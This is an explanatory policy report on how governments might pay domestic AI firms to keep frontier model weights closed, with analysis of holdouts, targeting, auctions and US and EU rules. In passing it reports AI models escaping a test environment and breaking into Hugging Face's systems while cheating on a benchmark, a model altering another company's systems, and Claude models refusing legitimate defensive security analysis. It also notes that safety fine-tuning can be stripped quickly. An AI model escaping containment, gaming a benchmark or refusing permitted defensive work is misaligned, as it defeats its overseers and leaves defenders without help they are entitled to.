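# Domestic incentives for AI firms to keep frontier model weights closed

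## What open release is, and what a government could offer to prevent it

Domestic incentives to keep model weights closed are benefits that a government offers its own AI companies on condition that they do not publish the weights of their most capable models. Some developers let anyone download their models, while others keep the weights private and sell access. Several governments now see unrestricted download of the strongest models as a security problem, though this is disputed. A government that wants to prevent open release can ban it or offer companies benefits for keeping their weights closed. Few people have written about such incentives, so much of their design has to be inferred from similar cases.

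### Weights, and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model produces useful output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The weights are the product of that spending, and they fit in a set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, or alter it by training it a little further on examples they choose, which is called fine-tuning.

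Developers vary in how much access they give to their models. Some keep a model entirely in-house. More often, customers use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Some companies also allow fine-tuning through the API. In all these cases the model is closed, because its weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Most developers of open-weight models release only the weights, but a few also publish their training data and code, which comes closer to what programmers mean by "open source".

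Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the important dividing line in this range at public download, because that changes the developer's relation to the model. A company that serves a model from its own machines can quickly tighten a filter, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the model down, but it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer.

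A developer cannot recall model weights once others have copied them. In early 2023, Meta was giving the weights of a language model only to people who applied for them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that the weights leaked on 3 March, that Meta fought for a time to have the spreading copies taken down, and that by 18 July it had published the successor, Llama 2, for open download. Removing a model from the big hosting sites may keep casual users from finding it, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real barrier, but a determined person needs only one surviving copy. Licence terms do not reliably stop determined users either. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point to allegations that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it.

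Users can also remove a model's safeguards once its weights are released. Anyone running the model themselves can leave out external protections, such as filters that screen requests and staff who ban abusive accounts. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user with the weights can train the refusals away. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes can undo current protective fine-tuning. It describes removing dangerous material from the training data as more promising. In the institute's joint experiments, this resisted tampering over ten times better than defences added afterwards. But it can't help when someone discovers a danger in a model that is already in circulation.

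The same permanence is a good part of what users like about open weights. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that users can run such a model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or vanish. A government that pays firms to keep weights closed is also paying to withhold these benefits.

### An offer, as against an order

Suppose an American company called Tarn has finished a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its day) and plans to publish the weights in the spring.

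Congress could ban open release. Tarn would then be forbidden to publish its weights and would receive nothing in return. Senator Josh Hawley's bill is a ban of this kind, though it would prohibit all trade in AI models with China, including open models, rather than publication itself.

Congress could instead require Tarn to apply to an agency for a licence to publish its weights, which the agency could refuse. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion put export controls on closed model weights but not open ones, as Just Security noted. Under a similar rule, Tarn could avoid the controls by publishing its weights.

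A general subsidy gives Tarn cheap computing whatever it does with the resulting model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses the European Union's AI Factories as its example. In its analysis, the effect of such a subsidy depends partly on how developers adjust their openness in response. Tarn might well take the subsidy, train a better model and publish its weights.

In a voluntary pledge, Tarn announces that it will hold the weights back, but it can change its mind and face nothing worse than embarrassment. In 2023, the White House asked AI companies to secure their weights. Anthropic went further in 2026, keeping its Mythos model from general release under its own safety policy because of what the model could do in cyberattacks.

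An inducement is a benefit that Tarn receives only if it agrees not to release specified weights. If Tarn declines, it can lawfully publish and is no worse off than if nobody had made the offer. The benefit would be a subsidy if it came without the condition, and the arrangement would be a ban with compensation if Tarn couldn't decline. A government could obscure whether declining leaves Tarn worse off by imposing an expensive test on every frontier developer and then waiving it for those that stay closed. Tarn's lawyers would probably call this a fine for publishing rather than an offer of relief, with some justification if the test had no other purpose.

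An inducement can also satisfy the definition without changing what a company does. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* describes OpenAI approving an open model in part because it was weaker than the company's own closed ones, and Meta suggesting that it might keep its most advanced future models behind a paywall. Nobody had paid either company. The government wants its money to make a company withhold weights that it would otherwise have released.

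### What the government has to offer

Five benefits look usable as incentives to keep weights closed. Cash would work too, but governments already give technology companies these five in some form.

Regulatory relief means lighter duties for a company that keeps its weights closed, such as fewer filings or a quicker review. The company saves time and money, while the government loses some of the information or control that the duties gave it.

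A preference in government purchasing brings the company sales and a prestigious customer, but it leaves agencies with fewer suppliers to choose from and may raise the prices they pay.

A government would protect firms from liability through a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a firm from specified claims if it meets stated conditions. The government would give up a deterrent against carelessness, but people who suffer harm and can no longer sue for it would bear much of the burden.

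Publicly funded computing gives the company machine time, which is among its largest expenses. Universities and smaller firms would otherwise have used those machines.

Unlike the other incentives, help with security is something the government wants the company to have anyway. Closed weights are worth stealing, and a thief is unlikely to leave the safeguards in place. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers, and they noted that companies lack governments' classified intelligence about threats. Sharing that intelligence requires expert staff and carries some risk to the government's own secrets. Making this help conditional is awkward because a company that refuses the deal on one model may still have others that the government wants protected.

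### One release is enough

If ten companies can each build a model with some dangerous ability and nine keep theirs closed, the tenth can still put that ability on the internet. A developer that keeps releasing weights when others have agreed not to is a holdout. Özcan and colleagues describe the present situation similarly, saying that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another thinks is too dangerous to open.

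A company that releases its weights when others keep theirs closed need not be reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups whose members all care only about the common good, and where any one member can take a step that affects everybody. If each acts on personal judgment, the step happens more often than is best. Ten careful laboratories will make ten different estimates of the danger of releasing weights, some too high and some too low, and the laboratory with the lowest estimate will decide the outcome for all of them. Commercial motives make this worse. The paper proposes a norm against acting alone, and a government inducement could pay companies to follow such a norm.

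How much does a partial agreement achieve, then? Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about it. Withholding a model delays only those people who have no other route to something as good, and the routes include theft, imitation and releases by competitors or foreign developers. Commey gives each route a constant rate of success per year. A person trying them all waits for whichever comes first, so the rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum:

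average wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

As an invented example, theft and imitation together might have a rate of 0.3 a year, and seven other developers might each publish an equivalent model at a rate of 0.1. The rates sum to 1.0, so the average wait until the first of these events is one year. If one of the seven agrees not to publish, the wait grows to about 1.1 years, a gain of some six weeks. If six agree, it reaches 2.5 years, and the seventh agreement raises it to 3.3 years, a gain of ten months. The calculation assumes that developers act independently, which they don't, since one big release tends to provoke others. Partial restraint does lengthen the wait, but most of the gain comes from the final agreements, and once any holdout publishes, everyone who can run the model has access to it.

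A government looks first to domestic companies because it can sign contracts with them, take them to its own courts over a breach, and stop the money. It has no such hold on foreign laboratories. Its tools there are mostly trade restrictions, and Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that those work only at particular chokepoints once weights are public. Most of the relevant releases come from outside the United States, so the companies an American offer could most easily reach are not the likeliest to refuse it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open models.

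### Has any government paid for closure?

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have given a developer money, or anything else of value, in return for a promise not to publish weights. The incentive remains a proposal, and claims about how companies would respond rest on guesswork or analogy.

Officials have mostly considered mandatory restrictions. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a survey of options by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, covers prohibitions, export controls, licensing and staged release. It mentions subsidies, procurement rules and regulatory support only as ways to promote open models. Zhang finds that official bodies have acknowledged restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards available but still have no clear mechanism for doing it. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight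 AI Models* (July 2026), Uren reported that the US and Chinese governments both intended to rein in open weights, the US by blacklisting Chinese companies and China, apparently, by restricting exports.

China has come closest to adopting a rule that favours closed weights. The export controls it proposed in October, described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps. A Chinese developer could therefore avoid the controls by keeping its weights at home and selling access to foreigners. This gives developers some incentive to keep weights closed, but only by exempting them from a control that the same draft creates. But the draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing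 for open-source exports. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) interprets Beijing as still undecided about how to weigh openness against control.

If anything, American policy now leans towards openness. When the Trump administration set up voluntary federal testing of frontier models in 2026, it told the leading companies that open-weight models would be exempt. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), applauded that choice. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for developers that publish their weights, which would use one of the five benefits to reward openness instead. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026,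 *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Research on rewarding restraint is also thin. Bengio and colleagues discuss tax credits, public procurement and reduced regulatory hurdles as "positive" incentives, but for work that helps society withstand AI's harms rather than for restraint. The closest theoretical work is an older paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), which modelled a technology race and compared punishing unsafe competitors with rewarding safe ones. Punishment could slow the unsafe competitors, but it could also stifle innovation through over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewards kept competitors' choices safe without stifling innovation. However, rewards could also speed up development, which a government worried about the next frontier model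 may not want to fund.

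## Choosing which models and firms the offer should reach

A government making such an offer has to decide which models to cover and which firms are eligible. If it covers too many models, it pays firms to withhold useful ones that do little harm. If it picks the wrong firms, most of the money goes to companies that were never going to publish their weights.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

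In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). American technology companies responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

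Twenty-five organisations signed at first, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The signatories argue that open weights let a startup or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect competition among developers to lower prices, and want customers to be able to keep their own data and change suppliers. They also argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that outside researchers will find faults that a closed developer's staff miss. They concede that open weights carry real risks but oppose prohibition.

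Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July denying that the company had ever sought a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he fears that a capable model could quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while vaccines and treatments would take years to reach everyone. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not for weaker ones.

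The best argument for a narrow offer is that the danger comes from a few abilities, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computer systems, while most of the benefits the signatories describe come from ordinary work. A government that paid firms to withhold every large model would lose those benefits and gain little safety.

An incident that same month gave some support to the signatories' argument about defenders. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The staff then turned to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the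 Chinese company Z.ai, and it helped them reconstruct the intrusion.

The incident shows that defenders need models that will do security work, but not that everyone needs them. Anthropic's alternative is vetted access. The Next Web reports that the company's Project Glasswing lets approved organisations use its cyber models to find and fix flaws without receiving the weights. But someone has to approve each organisation, and a company under attack may not have time to apply. Whether release favours defenders probably varies by field. A software company can send out a repair within days, so defenders with good models may keep up with attackers. Amodei's objection is stronger for biology, because nobody can vaccinate a population that quickly.

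Anthropic's critics also question its motives. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* names David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among those who see a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public protect established companies instead. Closed developers would gain if new rules made it harder for competitors to release models. Amodei replies that protection from competition has never been his goal and that his proposed tests would apply to Anthropic too. This only partly answers the concern, because a neutral test could still burden open developers more. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a filter or restrict who uses it, but the developer of an open model may have no remedy except to withhold it.

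The letter's backers have interests too. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. An inducement makes the worry about capture more concrete, because a badly designed one would give closed developers public money for what they already do.

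### Drawing the capability line

If the offer is to cover only dangerous models, the government needs a way to identify them. It could test what a model can do, measure the computing used to train it, or compare it with models people can already download.

Capability tests measure the danger most directly. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets risk thresholds by working back from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over the AI. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company evaluated the model under this framework, found that it met the thresholds for release, and published the weights on 15 October.

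But testing happens late, when the firm has already paid for the training and may have promised customers a release. Testers can also miss an ability that later fine-tuning brings out, so they should test an open model with its safeguards removed, as some users will run it. It also matters who runs the tests. Meta wrote the thresholds, ran the evaluation and stood to gain from a pass. An inducement would reverse that bias, because a firm paid to withhold dangerous models has a reason to find its own model dangerous. The government, or a tester with no stake in the payment, would have to judge the model. In July 2026 the United States had no detailed safety standards for models, as Axios noted.

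A computing threshold is easier to apply because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes the two figures used in the European Union. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³, as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose AI.

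By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter (a weight the model uses at a given step) and each token, which is a word or part of a word. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters. A model of that size would reach 10²⁵ operations at about 40 trillion tokens:

6 × 42 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

A developer could stop training at 39 trillion tokens and have nearly the same model while staying below the compute threshold. A more serious objection, from Gomes, is that removing safeguards through fine-tuning takes so little computing that no such threshold would catch it. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers can also fall below the threshold. Distillation weakens the measure further because it lets a developer build a much better model than the same amount of computing would otherwise allow.

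The government could instead cover only models well ahead of the best open one. This fits the purpose of the offer, because withholding a model no better than Kimi K3 delays almost nobody. Mozilla, which signed the letter, reported in *The state of open source AI* (September 2026) that the best open model trailed the closed leader by five points on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The average gap had been eight points, or about four months.

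But an average can hide the abilities that matter most. In the same report, Kimi K3 led a leaderboard for building websites and nearly tied with a closed rival on a test of work in a computer terminal, scoring 88.3 to the rival's 88.8. It was clearly behind on expert professional work. A new model could match Kimi K3 on the overall index and still be far ahead of it in virology. The line would also move with every new open release, including those from abroad.

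These measures work better together. The computing used to train a model can easily be used to choose which models to test. Testers can then check those models for dangerous abilities and run the same tests on the best models already available for download. The offer should cover a model only if it is dangerous and clearly more dangerous than the downloadable ones. If an equally dangerous model is already online, the government has a serious problem that paying a firm to withhold another won't solve.

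### Which developers still have a decision to change

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and keeps their weights closed. Nothing in its July statement suggests that it would publish a frontier model's weights without a government incentive.

OpenAI and Google release some models but keep their strongest ones closed. The letter they signed did not commit either company to publish anything. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but did not explain how that framework would work. An offer limited to frontier models would mostly reward both companies for what they already do. An offer that also covered their smaller models might change more decisions, but it would reward them for withholding the models that pose the least danger to the public.

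Meta is harder to place because its position keeps changing. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) called this a clean break from the open Llama family, although Zuckerberg said that open Muse models would follow. In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, and a long essay by Zuckerberg in favour of openness. Three weeks later it released Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would open the model's weights.

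On 12 October, Meta launched its most capable models, described in Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), through its API and coding product. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion total parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The licence limits commercial use but lets many developers use the model for free. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2 of Muse Spark, so Meta had already launched a newer version and a stronger model family when it released these weights.

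Meta now sells access to its best models and publishes the weights of an older one that is still powerful. A promise to keep Muse Wonder closed this winter might change nothing, since Meta may keep it closed anyway. A promise about the next Muse Spark release would be more likely to change what Meta does, as would a promise to keep Muse Wonder closed after Meta would otherwise have opened it. In that last case, the government would be buying a delay and should pay according to its length.

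Another group of companies builds its business on open release. Brookings lists Poolside, Reflection and Hugging Face in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. Companies in this field earn money by adapting models for customers, hosting them and building agents that carry out tasks. An American offer could reach Poolside and Reflection, while Hugging Face matters more as a host than as a developer of frontier models. If Meta is right that Muse Spark Open is the most capable American open-weight model, neither startup had published anything stronger by mid-October. Either might do so later, and a firm that attracts customers by publishing its models could lose a lot of money if it promised to stop.

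Nvidia is a special case because it gains from open models partly through chip sales. Those sales also rise when other companies release open models, so paying Nvidia to withhold its own would not remove its interest in open release.

So for now, only a few American firms could plausibly both build a model above the line and publish its weights. Meta is the clearest example.

### The acceptance price

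A firm's acceptance price is the smallest benefit for which it would give up a planned release. Publishing a model's weights can bring a firm outside developers, recruits and hosting revenue, and can force competitors to cut their prices. It can also reduce the firm's sales, because customers who download a model no longer need to pay for access. Executives' convictions may also affect the price. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes Zuckerberg's warning against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI. If Zuckerberg means it, Meta's acceptance price will be higher than an estimate based on its accounts.

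Let g be a firm's expected gains from publishing its model weights minus its expected losses, and let B be the value of the government's offer to that firm. If g is zero or less, the firm would have stayed closed anyway, so it takes B without changing its decision. If g is positive but no greater than B, the firm accepts and withholds weights it would have released. If g is greater than B, the firm refuses and publishes.

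Suppose the government offers the same amount to each of four firms: Alder, Birch, Cairn and Tarn, the company from the earlier example. It can't tell which ones plan to publish. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars.

| Firm | Gain from releasing | Response to an offer of 60 | Response to an offer of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | −400 | Accepts, no change | Accepts, no change |
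| Birch | −100 | Accepts, no change | Accepts, no change |
| Cairn | +50 | Accepts, decision changed | Accepts, decision changed |
| Tarn | +150 | Refuses and publishes | Accepts, decision changed |
| **Total cost** | | **180** | **640** |
| **Changed decisions** | | **1** | **2** |

The smaller offer costs 180 million dollars and changes only Cairn's decision. Two-thirds of the money goes to Alder and Birch, which would lose money by publishing. The larger offer also changes Tarn's decision, but it raises the total by 460 million dollars, to 640 million, because every firm gets the higher amount. Cairn and Tarn together stood to gain only 200 million from publishing, so the government pays 440 million more than it would have needed to if it had known the least each firm would accept.

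The smaller offer may still be the worse bargain, because Tarn would not accept it. If Tarn's model can do everything Cairn's can, the 180 million dollars will have bought almost nothing. A low price attracts the firms that care least about publishing, but the public benefit may depend on whether the most reluctant firm also accepts.

In practice the government doesn't know these numbers. A firm knows more about its own plans and has good reason to overstate what it would lose. It might even announce a release it never intended, to be paid for cancelling it.

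### Evidence from paying people not to act

Governments and charities have more experience of paying landowners to leave forests standing. In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) tested such payments in 121 villages in western Uganda. They chose 60 of the villages by lottery and offered forest owners there 28 dollars per hectare a year for two years if they left their trees alone. Owners who joined had to enrol all their primary forest, and monitors made spot checks. The researchers compared satellite images taken before the programme and near its end.

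About 32% of eligible owners enrolled. Tree cover fell by 4.2% in villages with payments and by 9.1% in villages without them, and the researchers found no sign that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land. They estimated that delaying the carbon emissions was worth 2.4 times the programme's cost.

Many Ugandan owners were likely to cut trees, since about 85% had felled some in the three years before the study. But more than 90% of the tree cover in the unpaid villages survived, so much of the money probably went to protect trees in no immediate danger. The programme was still worthwhile because the payments were small compared with the damage they prevented.

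Other programmes paid more often for inaction that would have happened anyway. Ecuador's scheme prevented deforestation on only about 1.5% of the forest it paid for between 2008 and 2014, according to *Are government incentives effective for avoided deforestation in the tropical Andean forest?*. In 13 communities in southern Mexico the share was between 12% and 14.7%, which *How Effective Are Biodiversity Conservation Payments in Mexico?* describes as high.

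The United States runs the world's largest auction of this kind, the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to take land out of cultivation. In *Additionality and Asymmetric Information in Environmental Markets*, Aspelund and Russo (2023) linked farmers' bids to satellite records of their land. They compared bidders just above the winning score with bidders just below it, since the two groups should differ only in whether they got contracts. Three-quarters of the winners near the cut-off would have conserved the land without the payment.

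These studies support the idea that conditional payments can stop people from doing something profitable. They also show that the result depends heavily on what recipients would have done without the payment. American frontier AI looks more like Ecuador than Uganda in that respect, because most leading firms already keep their best models closed.

The comparison is limited because a single release can undo the benefit of several other firms' promises, whereas a forest owner who breaks a contract and clears one hectare leaves the neighbours' trees standing. The Ugandan researchers could survey more than a thousand owners and learn that the payment was, on average, somewhat more than they earned from timber. No such survey of AI firms exists, and there are too few firms for a useful randomised trial. The harm done by a dangerous model also has no agreed price, unlike a tonne of carbon, so a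 government could not easily work out whether a costly offer was worth making.

### Uniform offers, targeted offers and auctions

Ferraro (2005), writing about conservation payments, considered three approaches for a buyer who doesn't know the lowest price each seller would accept. The buyer can gather information about sellers' likely costs, offer a menu of contracts designed so that different sellers choose different ones, or hold an auction. Ferraro thought the evidence was too thin to say definitively which was best.

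A uniform offer needs none of this, because every firm with a covered model gets the same terms. Officials have little room for favouritism and don't have to guess any firm's plans. The drawback is the money paid to firms like Alder and Birch.

A targeted offer goes only to firms that would otherwise probably publish their weights. In the example, the government could change Cairn's decision for 60 million dollars and Tarn's for 160 million, a total of 220 million. It would need evidence of what each firm planned before it knew about the money, such as past releases, draft licences or contracts with hosting companies. A firm that had already chosen to stay closed would get nothing, and might reasonably complain that the government was rewarding its less cautious competitors.

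An auction to set the price would choose the wrong firms if it simply accepted the lowest bids. If the government bought two promises this way, Alder and Birch would win with very low bids, because staying closed costs them nothing. Cairn and Tarn would both still publish, so the auction would change no decisions. Aspelund and Russo find that auctions work better when the scoring also reflects how much each contract is likely to change the bidder's behavior. For AI models, officials would have to estimate how likely each bidder was to publish without a contract, and they would need the same information to target an offer.

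Auctions keep prices down because the buyer can turn away expensive sellers, but a firm turned away from this auction would publish its model. If the government needs promises from both Cairn and Tarn, neither has much reason to bid low.

The government might learn more by adding a condition to its offer. Suppose it offered 160 million dollars to any firm that withheld its dangerous model and also published an older, safer one. Cairn and Tarn might gladly accept. Alder and Birch would be giving away a product that they sell, and if that cost each of them 200 million dollars, they would decline. The government would then pay 320 million dollars instead of 640 million and still change two decisions. These figures are also invented, and a real firm could collect the payment by publishing a worthless model unless the terms specified which model it had to release. The condition would cost the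 least for firms that already want to publish, and it would preserve some of the benefits of openness.

So few American firms are near the threshold that negotiating with each one seems more practical than holding an auction. The government could start with Meta's next large Muse Spark model, ask for evidence that Meta planned to publish its weights, and test it against existing open models before discussing a price.

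## Regulatory relief, and existing rules that reward open release

Before a government designs new relief for closed models, it should work out how much its existing rules favor open ones. Suppose Tarn would gain 150 million dollars by publishing its weights, and 40 million of that comes from looser rules for open models (the figures are invented). If the government ended this favorable treatment, the smallest payment Tarn would accept to keep its weights closed would fall from 150 million to 110 million dollars, at no cost to the budget.

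American policy has favoured openness since at least July 2025, though more specific rewards for it came later. Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025) describes President Trump's call for developers to make open models freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify.

### The federal review and its exemption for open weights

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the company and officials choose together. The order creates no licence or permit. The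 law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that developers still control when they release their models.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the detailed framework that officials showed companies in August does. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. During the review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. A company planning to publish its model's weights would not face the review or these restrictions.

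Several large developers had already agreed to government testing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the spring. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those at the August briefing, though attending did not commit them to submitting a model. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), officials left most smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework's text.

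It is unclear whether the exemption still stands. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 5 August that officials had told companies they might add open models later. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier level. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed the change. The framework was secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September, so developers left out of the briefings couldn't look up whether open models were exempt.

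On paper, the exemption gives open developers little advantage, because a closed developer can also decline the review. But MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the programme voluntary in name only, since the government could respond to a refusal with export controls or some other intervention. If so, an open developer saves up to a month and avoids having to arrange secure storage. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, and that plan alone would have exempted the newer model from review under the August framework.

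Some of this may be deliberate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models." An administration with that fear would not want to reward firms for keeping their weights closed.

### What the June directive did to Anthropic

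On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A US official confirmed this to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The requirement applied worldwide and covered even foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff in the United States, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

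In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent statutory process for doing so.

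The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the option of reimposing the controls. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

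The directive's legal basis was doubtful. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and Mayer Brown describes the department's new position as novel. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

A company choosing between open and closed release could conclude from this episode that closure exposes it and its customers to sudden interruption by the government. Anthropic could comply with the letter because it still controlled the models. If it had published the weights, customers with their own copies could have kept using them. Some European lawmakers were soon talking about an American "kill switch". However, officials could send a similar letter before a company published anything, and most companies that release weights also sell other products that the government can reach.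 The episode lasted less than three weeks and involved a developer that was not going to publish anyway, so it is weak evidence of how Meta would respond.

The government could offer developers of closed models a form of relief that costs almost nothing by promising them advance notice of any suspension, written reasons for it and a limit on how long it lasts. The Commerce Department could adopt this procedure on its own, but only Congress could make it hard for a later administration to abandon. The procedure would slow officials down somewhat, so they would want an exception for emergencies. The more loosely they interpreted that exception, the less the promise would be worth to companies.

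### Where the European exemption stops

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 removes both duties for a model under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that charges for the model loses the exemption.

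The exemption also ends once a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act therefore rewards openness in ordinary models but, at least formally, treats open and closed frontier models alike. Meta's Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify for the exemption even if it fell below the threshold, because its licence limits commercial use.

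*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when an exemption like this would change a release decision. In the paper, a developer chooses how open to make its AI model, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). A second company then fine-tunes the AI model for a particular use, and the two companies bargain over the revenue. The regulator sets a threshold θ, and a developer that is less open than θ bears a cost p, which represents the duties that open models are exempt from.

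The developer is indifferent between staying closed and opening just enough to reach the threshold when

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

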